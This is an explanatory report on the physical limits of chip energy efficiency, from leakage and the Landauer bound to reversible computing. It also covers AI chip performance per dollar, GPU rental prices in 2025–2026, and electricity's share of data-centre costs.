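The obstacle was leakage, the small current that a transistor lets through even when it is switched off. The amount depends on the transistor's threshold, the gate voltage at which it turns on. In an ideal transistor at room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts raises the leakage tenfold. Shrinking the transistor doesn't change that figure, which comes from the thermal energy of the electrons. Engineers who lower the supply voltage must therefore either keep the threshold where it is and accept slower switching, or lower it too and accept more leakage across the whole chip, including its idle parts.

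Leakage was about 0.01% of switching power when transistor features were 1 micrometre across, and about 10% when they were 0.1 micrometres, according to figures that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) collected in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. In the early 2000s the industry forecast that leakage would overtake switching within the decade. It didn't, partly because manufacturers moved to FinFETs, transistors whose gate wraps around the channel and shuts off the current better. A 2014 study put leakage below 2% of a processor's energy. But the supply voltage has stayed at around 0.7 volts.

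With the voltage fixed, the same 1.4-fold shrink cuts switching energy only 1.4-fold. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) note in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* that capacitance still falls in each new generation, and switching energy falls with it.

Wires now account for a larger share of the energy used per calculation. A centimetre of wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads whatever the size of the transistors, and Ho and colleagues found no improvement in this figure in industry reports from 2007 to 2022. Sending one bit across a chip takes about 600 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule), compared with about 150 for the circuits that do a whole 16-bit operation.

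### Where the later gains came from

Since voltage cuts ended, designers have got much of their energy savings by reducing the overhead of each calculation. An ordinary processor has to fetch and decode an instruction and send the numbers to the right circuit. In a graphics processor (GPU), many arithmetic circuits carry out the same instruction on different numbers, so they share that overhead.

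NVIDIA went further in 2017 with tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole tables of numbers. In one clock cycle, the first version could multiply two four-by-four tables and add the result to a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Tensor cores also move less data. Each number in the first two tables is used in four multiplications, so the circuit reads 32 numbers instead of the 128 that separate multiplications would read. The saving is greater with larger tables, but it only applies to calculations that use the same numbers repeatedly, as AI models do when they handle many requests together.

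Shorter numbers take less energy to move and much less to multiply. In the simplest design, a multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the number of bits cuts the circuit to a quarter of its size. In practice, halving the bits usually only doubles the speed.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) reports that, on average, tensor cores were about 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers, and about 13 times as fast with 8-bit whole numbers, as the same chip's ordinary 32-bit circuits. On the H100, they were 15 and 30 times as fast. Some of the speedup comes from the tensor cores themselves and from NVIDIA's decision to give these formats more of the chip, rather than from the shorter numbers.

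### How fast AI chips are improving

Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, uses Epoch AI's hardware data and finds that efficiency has doubled about every two years. In 16-bit operations on tensor cores, the H100 reaches 1.4 trillion per joule and Meta's MTIA chip 2.1 trillion. Other measures give quite different rates:

| What improves, per watt | Number format | Gain per year | Doubling time |
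|---|---|---|---|
| Best NVIDIA data-centre GPU of each year, 2007–2025 | 32-bit at first, 16-bit from 2016 | 55% | 1.6 years |
| Leading AI chips (Rahman) | 16-bit for the chips named | 40% | 2 years |
| Best supercomputer, 2013–2023 | 64-bit | 31% | 2.6 years |
| AI chips, 2010–2023 (Epoch AI) | 32-bit throughout | 26% | 3 years |
| Memory bandwidth of the best NVIDIA GPUs | does not apply | 19% | 3.9 years |

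The 55% from Del Sozzo and colleagues is close to Koomey's original pace, but part of it comes from the introduction of 16-bit circuits and then tensor cores, which they say raised performance roughly tenfold. NVIDIA's chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so the researchers used 32-bit speeds for earlier years. Without the tenfold gain, the average over the 18 years would be about 37%.

They criticise "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang, for a worse form of the same problem. It tracks peak speed while the number format shrinks from 16 bits to 4, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

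Most of the B300's efficiency gain over the H100 comes from using a shorter number format. At its rated power, the B300 does about 12.7 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, nine times the H100's figure for 16-bit operations. Its 8-bit speed implies about 2 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, only 1.45 times the H100's figure, so 16-bit arithmetic became only about 13% more efficient a year between 2022 and 2025. The shorter format accounts for the remaining factor of six.

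One pair of chips is thin evidence, and a longer interval looks better. The B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), which is a gain of 32% a year. (The same page gives the general trend as 40% a year and also as a doubling every 2.7 years. These don't match, since doubling every 2.7 years means 29%.)

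A company whose models work well with 4-bit numbers gets the ninefold gain. But shorter number formats can't provide many more gains, because 4 bits can be halved only twice before reaching a single bit. Epoch AI thinks chip makers had taken most of the easy gains by 2025. The fixed-format rates of 26% to 32% are therefore a better guide to the future than 40% or 55%.

All these chip figures are based on rated power and peak speed. Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic, so programs that spend most of their time waiting for data will have gained less in energy efficiency than any of the arithmetic rates would imply.

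### Landauer's bound

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information must produce heat. For example, a machine erases information when it resets a memory cell to 0, if the cell was equally likely to hold 0 or 1. Boltzmann's formula gives the cell's entropy as *S* = *k* ln *W*, where *W* is the number of states it could be in and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

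Before the reset *W* is 2, and afterwards it is 1, so the cell's entropy falls from *k* ln 2 to zero. The second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least *k* ln 2. Heat *Q* flowing into surroundings at temperature *T* raises their entropy by *Q*/*T*. Therefore:

*Q* ≥ *kT* ln 2

The Landauer limit, the theoretical minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin (27 °C). Computers erase bits all the time, even when no programmer asks them to delete anything. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If it gives 0, there are three possible pairs of inputs, and the output doesn't show which pair produced it.

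Real circuits use far more energy than this bound. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) puts the energy of one switching operation in modern logic at a thousand to a million times the bound. Mamaluy and colleagues calculate 30 to 50 attojoules (millionths of a picojoule), or 10,000 to 17,000 times the bound, for a single transistor of the latest type, whose gate holds fewer than 300 electrons.

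Thermal noise accounts for part of this gap. Random thermal motion can flip a bit, and in the simplest model the chance of this each time a transistor switches is *e* to the power −*E*/*kT*, where *E* is the energy barrier between 0 and 1. If *E* is only *kT* ln 2, the chance is one half and the bit is useless. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, the chip makes about 4.6 × 10²⁶ switches a year. Keeping errors below one a year requires a barrier of ln(4.6 × 10²⁶), or about 61, times *kT*.

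Mamaluy and colleagues take 100 *kT*, or 0.4 attojoules, as the practical minimum energy for reliable logic. Today's transistors still use around 100 times that much. Neural networks tolerate some errors, so a chip built only for them might go below the minimum.

Voltage is harder to reduce. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but at that voltage it passes only about four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues think the extra circuits needed to correct the resulting errors would use up the energy saved. In tests on multiplier circuits, energy use was lowest at about 0.2 volts, and other researchers think practical chips need 0.5 volts.

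### How much room present chips have left

Ho and colleagues, at Epoch AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to estimate the limit for CMOS itself. In their model, the energy of one operation is the energy of switching transistors plus the energy of charging wires:

*E* = *Q* × *N* + *c* × *L* × *N* × *V*²

Here *Q* is the energy per switch, *N* the number of transistors that switch in one operation, *c* the wires' capacitance per unit length, *L* the wire length per transistor and *V* the voltage. The researchers leave out leakage because it is far smaller than the other two terms in nearly all their scenarios.

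The researchers base *N* on a 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors. If only a tenth of them switch each time, *N* is 30. Real chips also need control circuits, which the researchers estimate add a factor of ten on the H100, so they set the upper limit of *N* at 3,000. The other ranges are below, along with Mamaluy and colleagues' figure for the energy of a current transistor.

| | Chips today | Assumed range at the limit |
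|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 30–50 attojoules | 0.03–1 attojoule |
| Wire capacitance per centimetre | 2 picofarads | 0.2–2 picofarads |
| Wire length per transistor | 240 nanometres | 12.5–190 nanometres |
| Supply voltage | 0.7 volts | 0.1–0.6 volts |

The researchers drew values at random from these ranges many times, which gave a central estimate for the limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the H100, they assumed that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one. That puts the limit at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times what the H100 achieves. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the room for improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

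If energy efficiency improved 40% a year, chips would achieve the full 207-fold improvement about 16 years after the H100's release in 2022. At 26% a year, it would take 23 years. The B300 has already made a little of that improvement and has about 140-fold left in 16-bit operations, or 370-fold in 4-bit operations. The two figures differ because switching from 16-bit to 4-bit operations makes the B300 only six times more efficient, while the researchers' rule predicts 16 times.

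The estimate's main weakness is that it leaves out memory. Ho and colleagues count only the wires inside the arithmetic circuits, which makes sense for an upper bound. But at their limit a 4-bit operation would take about 0.2 femtojoules, while by their figures fetching a 4-bit number from today's main memory takes about 20 picojoules. A program would have to use each number about 100,000 times before the arithmetic took as much energy as the fetching. Unless memory also becomes far more efficient, programs will stop getting more efficient long before the arithmetic reaches its limit.

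Later work has not settled how far the energy per operation can fall. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, simply adopts the figure. The neuromorphic review gives a much higher floor of about 100 femtojoules per operation. That can't be right for every number format, since the B300 is already rated at about 79 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation. It may be more accurate for formats with more bits.

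Mamaluy and colleagues estimate the energy per calculation starting from the transistor. A digital circuit that multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total uses 0.1 to 5 picojoules in logic alone, because thousands of transistors must switch. Data movement and other overheads bring a working system to between 10 and 100 picojoules per operation, which is consistent with the 22 picojoules implied by Ostrovsky's chatbot figures. They conclude that better switches alone can't bring this below 0.1 picojoules. They favour analogue circuits that do the same job with a few charge transfers, but such circuits need transistors designed for different properties, and the researchers are still proposing ways to simulate them.

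A US Department of Energy roadmap sets targets of a 100-fold improvement in energy efficiency in ten years and a 1,000-fold improvement in twenty. Meeting the first target would require efficiency to grow by 58% a year, faster than Koomey's original trend. The second target exceeds Ho and colleagues' central estimate of how much further CMOS can improve.

### Reversible computing

Landauer's bound applies to erasing information, so a computer that never erased any could in principle avoid it. Such a computer needs gates whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*. It passes *a* and *b* through unchanged and flips *c* only if both are 1. If *c* starts at 0, the third output is *a* AND *b*. Putting the three outputs through the same gate again restores the inputs.

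The extra outputs build up during a long calculation, and erasing them would release the heat that keeping them had avoided. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in the 1970s that a machine can copy its final answer and then run the calculation backwards, which returns everything else to its starting state.

Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's bound, so the main reason to make them reversible is to recover some of the *CV*² that an ordinary circuit turns into heat. If the supply voltage rises slowly, little energy is lost in the resistance, and if it then falls slowly, most of the charge flows back to the supply. Engineers call this adiabatic switching. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a tool for designing such circuits, explains that they need reversible logic because the charge can flow back only if the circuit can undo the step that put it there. By the paper's estimate,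 reversible logic becomes worthwhile at energies about a million times Landauer's bound.

When the voltage rises slowly over a time *t*, charging a gate produces heat of about *CV*² × *RC*/*t*, where *C* is the capacitance, *V* the final voltage and *R* the resistance. Taking ten times as long therefore cuts the loss roughly tenfold. The extra gates and the backward steps also use energy, which *RENESIS* subtracts from each circuit's saving.

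The power supply also limits how much energy adiabatic chips can save. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) reports that about a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic CMOS test chips. As much energy flows into such a chip as into an ordinary one, and the saving comes from the energy the supply recovers for reuse. If the supply loses a tenth of the energy on each cycle, total use can fall at most tenfold, however good the logic is.

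The most advanced public attempt is Ice River, a test chip from the London startup Vaire Computing. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that the power supply that recycles the energy is on the chip itself. In tests in August 2025, the chip used about 30% less energy than a standard chip, according to TechRadar. That saving equals about one year of progress at Rahman's rate of 40% a year.

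Ice River is a proof of concept, and Vaire focused mostly on the power supply. The company told eeNews Europe that the logic consisted of simple, unoptimised adders and shift registers, and that its second chip would aim for competitive power, performance and area. Area could be a serious problem. *ZettaLith* (2025), a proposal for a very dense AI chip, rejects Vaire's approach because one resonator, the part that recycles the energy, is 34 micrometres across. About 90,000 transistors would fit in that space at the H100's density, although one resonator can serve many gates.

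Other proposals don't use transistors as switches. Loss (2026), in *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, suggests storing bits in the spins of single electrons at 4 kelvin and calculates that a gate could use less than *kT* ln 2, though nobody has built such a device. The low temperature doesn't save energy in itself, because even a perfect refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to room temperature, which exactly cancels the reduction in *kT* ln 2. Any saving has to come from the reversibility.

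If someone builds a good reversible chip, it will still have to compete on cost. The always-busy machine in the first section does 10¹⁸ calculations for $1.39, and electricity is only a quarter of that. Suppose a reversible version costs the same to buy and halves the energy per calculation by running at half the speed. The capital and labour cost per calculation then doubles, and the total for 10¹⁸ calculations rises to $2.26. At these prices, running a machine at half speed would not be worthwhile even if electricity were free.

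## What AI computing costs to buy and to rent

An AI chip's production cost is what its designer pays to have it made, its purchase price is what a customer pays for it, and its rental price is what someone pays to use it for an hour. A large buyer paid about $26,000 for an NVIDIA H100 in 2025, and by one measure, renting one cost $2.74 an hour in October 2026. NVIDIA doesn't disclose what the chip costs to make.

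A chip's production cost, purchase price and rental price can change by different amounts, even though the chip does the same calculations. The seller adds a margin to the production cost, and can add a bigger one when buyers have few alternatives. A company that buys chips to rent them out also has to cover servers, buildings, interest and the hours when nobody rents. In a shortage, it can charge more than these costs combined because customers are bidding for a fixed number of chips.

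### What a dollar bought from 2023 to 2025

In 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much computing speed buyers got for their money in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. The estimate covers 24 chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon:

*performance per dollar* = Σ(*sᵢ* × *nᵢ*) / Σ(*pᵢ* × *nᵢ*)

Here *sᵢ* is the speed of chip *i*, *pᵢ* its price and *nᵢ* the number sold in the quarter. A chip that accounts for half the quarter's spending therefore has half the weight in the average. Speed means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations count the same as 4,000 trillion 4-bit ones. Prices are in constant 2025 dollars and cover the chip on its card or module, but not the server.

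By this measure, performance per dollar rose from about 560 billion bit-operations per second in early 2023 to 1.4 trillion in late 2025. The fitted trend is 49% growth a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years and the price of a calculation falls by a third each year. Growth calculated from only the first and last quarters is 40% a year. The fitted trend is steeper because the figures dipped during 2023 and most of the growth came late.

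Until mid-2024, performance per dollar grew only 6% a year. Most spending went to the H100, whose price fell slowly, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Then NVIDIA's Blackwell generation arrived, accounting for 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 79% a year later. The two main Blackwell products, the GB200 and GB300, gave 1.8 and 2.3 times the performance per dollar of the H100. On average, chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, which had given only 23% more than those bought in 2023.

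The data cover only three years and one big change of generation. Epoch AI calculated its interval by resampling the 12 quarters, which can't account for the chance that the next generation will be late or disappointing. A nine-year comparison is reassuring because it also shows an improvement of 49% a year. In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as NVIDIA's P100 did at its launch in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance, so it provides about 37 times as much performance per dollar.

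The GB300 scores nearly 200 times as high as the P100, which was rated at about 20 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but only at its 4-bit speed. At its 8-bit speed, it scores about 120 times as high. Multiplying by the number of bits corrects for the format only if halving the bits doubles the speed, and on the GB300, going from 8 bits to 4 triples it. With the GB300's 8-bit speed, the growth from 2023 to 2025 would be about 40% a year, which is probably the better figure for anyone whose models don't work well with 4-bit numbers.

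Epoch AI uses a single price for each chip over the whole period, except for the H100 and the closely related H200, so the estimate also leaves out later discounts and price rises for the other chips.

Buyers spent more on AI computing even as each dollar bought more of it. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $39 billion of spending in 2023 and $196 billion in 2025, a fivefold increase. The computing speed purchased grew twelvefold over the same period.

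### Sellers' margins, and why Google's chips look cheaper

Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e provides 3.6 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar, about two and a half times as many as NVIDIA's GB300. Amazon's Trainium2 also provides more per dollar than any NVIDIA chip in the estimate. But for NVIDIA, Epoch AI uses the price an outside customer pays, which includes NVIDIA's profit. Because Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres and for customers who rent them, Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. That price includes the partners' margin, which is usually lower than NVIDIA's, but no profit for Google or Amazon.

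The price of renting a TPU includes a profit for Google, and an outside company would probably pay more to buy one than Google does. Google and its partner Broadcom recently began selling TPUs directly, but the data do not yet include those sales.

The gap gives a rough idea of how large NVIDIA's margin could be. If NVIDIA could have a GB300 made for as little, per unit of performance, as Google pays for a TPU v6e, production would cost 40% of the GB300's price and NVIDIA would keep the other 60%. This is a guess, because the two designs are quite different and the price Google pays already includes other firms' profit. If competition cut a 60% margin to 30%, the price would fall by 43% without any change in technology, as much as in about 17 months of progress at 49% a year.

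Buyers with less choice get less for their money. NVIDIA designed the H20, a cut-down version of the H100, to comply with American limits on exports to China. The H20 provided a third as much computing speed per dollar as the H100, yet buyers spent about $12 billion on it in 2024. This is partly because the H20 kept fast memory, which matters a lot for running trained models but isn't counted in computing speed per dollar.

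### From a $26,000 card to an hourly rent

With Epoch AI's factor of 0.24 for servers, an H100 card costs $26,000 × 0.24 = $6,240 a year. That is $0.71 an hour over the year's 8,760 hours, or about a quarter of the $2.74 hourly rent.

A card needs a server and a building to run in. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* gives a median asking price of $324,438 for a new server with eight H100s, or $40,555 per chip. Company disclosures collected in Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026) put the cost of a building with its power and cooling equipment at $14 million to $16 million per megawatt. The rest of this example assumes that each H100 draws 1.3 kilowatts including its share of the server, that power usage effectiveness (PUE) is 1.25, and that electricity costs ten cents a kilowatt-hour. It applies Epoch AI's lower factor of 0.13 to the building.

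| Cost of one H100 | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|
| The card | 0.71 |
| The rest of the server | 0.40 |
| Building, power and cooling equipment | 0.29 |
| Electricity | 0.16 |
| Total | 1.56 |

If customers rent the chip 80% of the time, each paid hour must bring in $1.95 to cover these costs. That leaves $0.79 an hour for staff, storage, the network between servers, and profit. The figures are approximate, and the server price is from 2026, after sellers had already raised prices. Even so, the price of the card alone is clearly the wrong comparison for the rent.

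At 8% interest, the card alone would cost $1.15 an hour if it lasted three years and $0.64 if it lasted six. The investor Michael Burry argued in 2025 that large technology companies were making their profits look better by assuming too long a life for their chips. Rents in 2026 were evidence against this, at least for the time being, because customers were still paying well to use a chip released in 2022.

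Rent also depends on how long the customer commits. Cape Fear Advisors compared annual prices per megawatt of computing capacity in company filings and presentations. CoreWeave, a neocloud (a company that specialises in renting out AI chips), charged about $40 million on contracts of three to six months. IREN, another neocloud, charged more than $20 million on recent three-year contracts and $9.7 million on a five-year contract with Microsoft. With roughly 480 GB300 chips per megawatt, these prices equal about $9.50, $4.80 and $2.30 per chip-hour. Contract length can't account for all of this fourfold difference, because the contracts also differ in date, chip type and customer, and CoreWeave doesn't disclose exactly how it counts megawatts.

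Cheaper borrowing explains little of the gap between Microsoft's price and CoreWeave's higher short-term price. IREN pays about 7.1% on the money it raised for the Microsoft contract and 9% on money for customers with weaker credit. Over five years, that difference adds about six cents an hour to the cost of an H100 and its share of the server. A five-year contract helps the owner more by protecting against an empty data centre in year four. Microsoft's price roughly covers the construction cost, with little left for power, staff and interest. At CoreWeave's short-term price, the rent would equal the construction cost in about thirteen months.

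### How far rents rose in 2026

In 2025 rents were falling. Carmen Li, who runs the price-data company Silicon Data, recalled in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that people had asked why anyone needed a price index when prices would only go down. By the time of that interview, on-demand rents at neoclouds had risen 15% to 20% since January 2026 for the A100, H100 and B200 alike. (The B200 is a Blackwell chip, like the GB200.)

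*The Great GPU Shortage*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, dates the turning point in H100 rental prices to October 2025, when a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour. By March 2026 the price had risen to $2.35. The October price was close to the $1.56 in the worked example, though a tenant on a one-year contract pays for every hour, used or not. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers and also helps arrange rentals.

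Ornn, a trading platform for AI computing, publishes another index. The venture capitalist Tunguz used it to show that the B200's price rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. In September, the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gave Ornn's prices for three chips and a 22% rise in the H100's price in one month.

| Chip | Date | Dollars per hour | Measure |
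|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | October 2025 | 1.70 | One-year contracts, SemiAnalysis |
| H100 | March 2026 | 2.35 | One-year contracts, SemiAnalysis |
| H100 | Early August 2026 | 2.69 | Ornn |
| H100 | 7 September 2026 | 3.28 | Ornn |
| H200 | Early March 2026 | 2.03 | Ornn, from its gap to the B200 |
| H200 | Late April 2026 | 3.15 | Ornn, from its gap to the B200 |
| H200 | 7 September 2026 | 4.56 | Ornn |
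| B200 | Early March 2026 | 2.31 | Ornn |
| B200 | Late April 2026 | 4.95 | Ornn |
| B200 | 7 September 2026 | 6.75 | Ornn |

Rental prices have clearly risen, but it isn't clear by how much. Ornn's price for a B200 in early March was slightly below SemiAnalysis's price that month for an H100, a much slower chip. Short-term rentals were probably unusually cheap in early March, and a rise measured from then looks larger than one measured from January.

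Rental prices reflect more than a chip's arithmetic speed. The newer H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, and in September it cost 39% more to rent. That made it more expensive per peak operation, but it may well be cheaper for programs limited by memory.

### Advertised and transacted prices

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two hourly prices for renting an H100 in mid-October. An index of completed rentals at neoclouds was at $2.74, while the median advertised on-demand rate was $3.53. The index gives more weight to large rentals. The advertised median comes from 36 listings by 34 providers, so a company with a few chips counts as much as a big one.

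The two measures also cover different kinds of deal. Most renting happens on privately negotiated contracts of six months or longer, and SemiAnalysis warns that there is no guarantee anyone pays the posted rates. For on-demand rentals, providers usually keep the price fixed and let the share of chips in use vary. They raise the price when all the chips are in use and cut it when too many are idle. Posted prices therefore stay flat for months and then jump, often after contract prices have already moved.

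Nebius, another neocloud, listed an H100 at $2.95 in May and at $4.50 from October, a rise of 53%, according to Scott (2026) in the *Foreign Policy Journal*. Scott adds that the new rates apply to a small part of Nebius's business.

Ornn builds its index only from completed transactions, according to Chowdhry (2026), in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*. That avoids list prices nobody pays, but it doesn't produce a single correct number. The index in EconoTimes's report had risen 4.6% in the 30 days to 16 October, from about $2.62 in mid-September. Ornn's price nine days before that was $3.28. Ornn's H100 price had also swung between the mid-$2 range and above $3 within a month, so a percentage rise depends heavily on the dates chosen.

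For the H100, SemiAnalysis combines posted prices with its contract surveys. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* limits how far any input can move in one step, to keep out errors. This makes the series steadier but might also make it slower to reflect a real jump.

### Why rents went up

Demand rose first, which SemiAnalysis attributes to AI agents that carry out long, multi-step tasks, image and video generation, and freely downloadable models that companies run on rented chips. The annualised revenue of Anthropic, one of the largest renters, rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Tunguz noticed that jumps in the B200's price tended to follow or coincide with the release of major new models. This is weak evidence, because companies now release models so often that almost any jump will fall near a release.

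Memory prices then jumped, which also made CPU servers more expensive. Makers of AI servers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, to protect their margins. Some neoclouds calculated that the new servers wouldn't earn enough and delayed or cancelled their orders. The chips in those orders would have reached the rental market in spring, and without them, rents on existing chips rose further.

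Supply couldn't increase quickly. SemiAnalysis lists shortages of advanced manufacturing capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, and of the fast memory those chips use. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. AI developers were also renewing their leases on H100s and H200s, in some cases at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier, so those chips didn't return to the market. Companies that couldn't get Blackwell chips then competed for what was left.

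Lenders also limited supply. SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan* reports that most banks still understand the rental market poorly and want the borrower to have a customer or guarantor with a strong credit rating. A neocloud with smaller customers therefore finds it harder to build, even when rents would cover the cost.

In spring, SemiAnalysis thought rents would probably keep rising. It argued that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. Rents did keep rising for several months, but the assumption that customers will keep spending looks shakier now. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026), an Axios article using Silicon Data's figures, an economist at the payments company Ramp says the heaviest business users of AI are slowing their spending the fastest, partly because cheap models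 are good enough for much of the work. Phillips also shows that prices per token fell in 2026 while chip rents rose. The price of an AI answer can therefore fall for a while as hardware costs rise, but the difference has to come out of someone's profits.

### Scarcity or the end of the trend?

The cost per calculation of renting an H100 rose in 2026 because available chips were scarce. The chip itself had not changed, and its owners had already paid for it, so higher memory and server prices had not raised what they spent on it.

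The rents on newer chips support this reading. A B200 does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100, but in September it cost 2.1 times as much to rent, so each operation was only about 10% cheaper. Buyers gained much more from new hardware. Hashrate Index lists a server with eight B300s at 1.68 times the price of one with eight H100s, which makes 8-bit arithmetic about 26% cheaper, and 4-bit arithmetic cheaper still. In a shortage, the owner of an old chip can charge nearly as much per calculation as the owner of a new one, so renters benefit little from improvements in chips.

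That doesn't prove the trend of 49% a year has continued. Epoch AI's estimate ends in December 2025, before the largest increases in server prices. Memory is a significant part of a chip's cost, and if it stays expensive, the performance per dollar of new hardware will improve more slowly, whatever happens to rents. The purchase price per unit of performance of the generation after Blackwell, measured in a fixed number format and including the server, will show whether the trend has continued.

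The gap between rent and the full cost of a new machine can also help show why rents have risen. If scarcity is the cause, rents should fall back towards that cost as new chips arrive. If the trend has broken, the cost will have risen too, and rents will stay permanently higher. In the worked example, the gap at October prices is $0.79 to $1.18 an hour, depending on how much of the time the chip is rented.

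Prices for contracts of different lengths give some idea of what buyers expect. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that long contracts were not always cheaper on Silicon Data's curve of expected future prices, because some companies were paying extra to secure chips. By October, the long contracts in Cape Fear Advisors' comparison were far cheaper per hour than the short ones. This suggests that buyers did not expect the shortage to last, since they would otherwise have bid up the five-year prices too. However, several of those contracts date from before the worst of the shortage, so their prices don't all reflect what buyers thought in October.

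By late November there were signs that the pressure on rents was easing. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, summarises reports by SemiAnalysis and others that SpaceX had cut its rent for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic had decided not to renew a lease on about 50,000 H200s. Ornn's price for the B300 was down 24% since mid-October, and its prices for the H200 and B200 were down 16% and 9% since early November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, from the same outlet, cites brokers who said that some AI startups were quietly trying to pass on servers they had rented.

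More supply is on the way. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, forecasts 50 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity in 2027, though the investor Brad Gerstner expects only about half as much. If that much capacity does open, SemiAnalysis thinks the shortage could shift from data centres to chips, which would keep rents up.

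H200 rental prices have so far fallen by less than they rose. SpaceX is offering to rent out the H200s that Anthropic gave up, at about $5 an hour for early 2027. That is 23% below the November market rate of $6.53, but more than the $4.56 Ornn reported in September and well over twice the March price.

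## What happens if energy prices rise

Data centres run on electricity, so a rise in its price makes their calculations more expensive. At present the effect is small. But a price rise could also stop the cost of a calculation from falling over the years, or it could be a sign that there isn't enough power for more chips at any price. These possibilities need separate answers, because a company that could easily pay ten times as much for electricity still can't run a data centre without a power supply.

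### Electricity's share of the cost

Epoch AI models a typical American data centre whose computing equipment can draw 1 gigawatt, with one of the big cloud companies as its owner. The total cost is about $8.5 million a year per megawatt, or $8.5 billion. That covers servers, networks, buildings, substations, land, staff, maintenance, taxes and water as well as electricity. For the electricity price, Epoch AI took each state's average industrial price in 2024 and gave more weight to states with more data-centre projects, which came to 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour. With a PUE of 1.14 and average use of 71% of the power capacity, the yearly bill is:

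1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7.1 billion kWh

7.1 billion kWh × $0.0834 ≈ $0.59 billion

Electricity makes up 7% of the cost of running the data centre, so doubling its price would raise that cost by 7%. If the price rose tenfold, the extra spending on electricity would be nine times $0.59 billion, which would raise the total cost by 63%. The total cost would double if electricity cost about $1.28 a kilowatt-hour, more than 15 times the price in the model.

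These percentages depend on how long the computing equipment lasts. Short-lived chips have a much higher capital cost per year, so the same electricity bill is a smaller share of the total.

| Life of computing equipment | Total cost per year | Electricity's share | Effect of doubled price | Effect of tenfold price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $13 billion | 4.5% | +4.5% | +41% |
| Epoch AI's main case | $8.5 billion | 7% | +7% | +63% |
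| 7 years | $7 billion | 8.4% | +8.4% | +76% |

Smith and colleagues assume that AI chips last five years, with a range of four to five and a half, so the top and bottom rows are fairly extreme.

Electricity also makes up a smaller share of the total cost when the hardware is expensive relative to the power it draws. The hypothetical machine in the first section cost $10,000 per kilowatt, and electricity was a quarter of its yearly cost. An H100 and its share of a server cost about $31,000 per kilowatt at 2026 asking prices, and electricity was 16 cents of the $1.56 hourly cost in the worked example. Doubling the price of electricity would add 16 cents an hour, whereas the chip shortage raised H100 rents by roughly a dollar an hour between October 2025 and October 2026.

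### Making chips takes energy too

The model's electricity bill doesn't include the energy that manufacturers use to make the chips and servers. The price of the hardware already includes that energy, so adding it to today's cost would count it twice. But higher energy prices would eventually make the hardware more expensive too.

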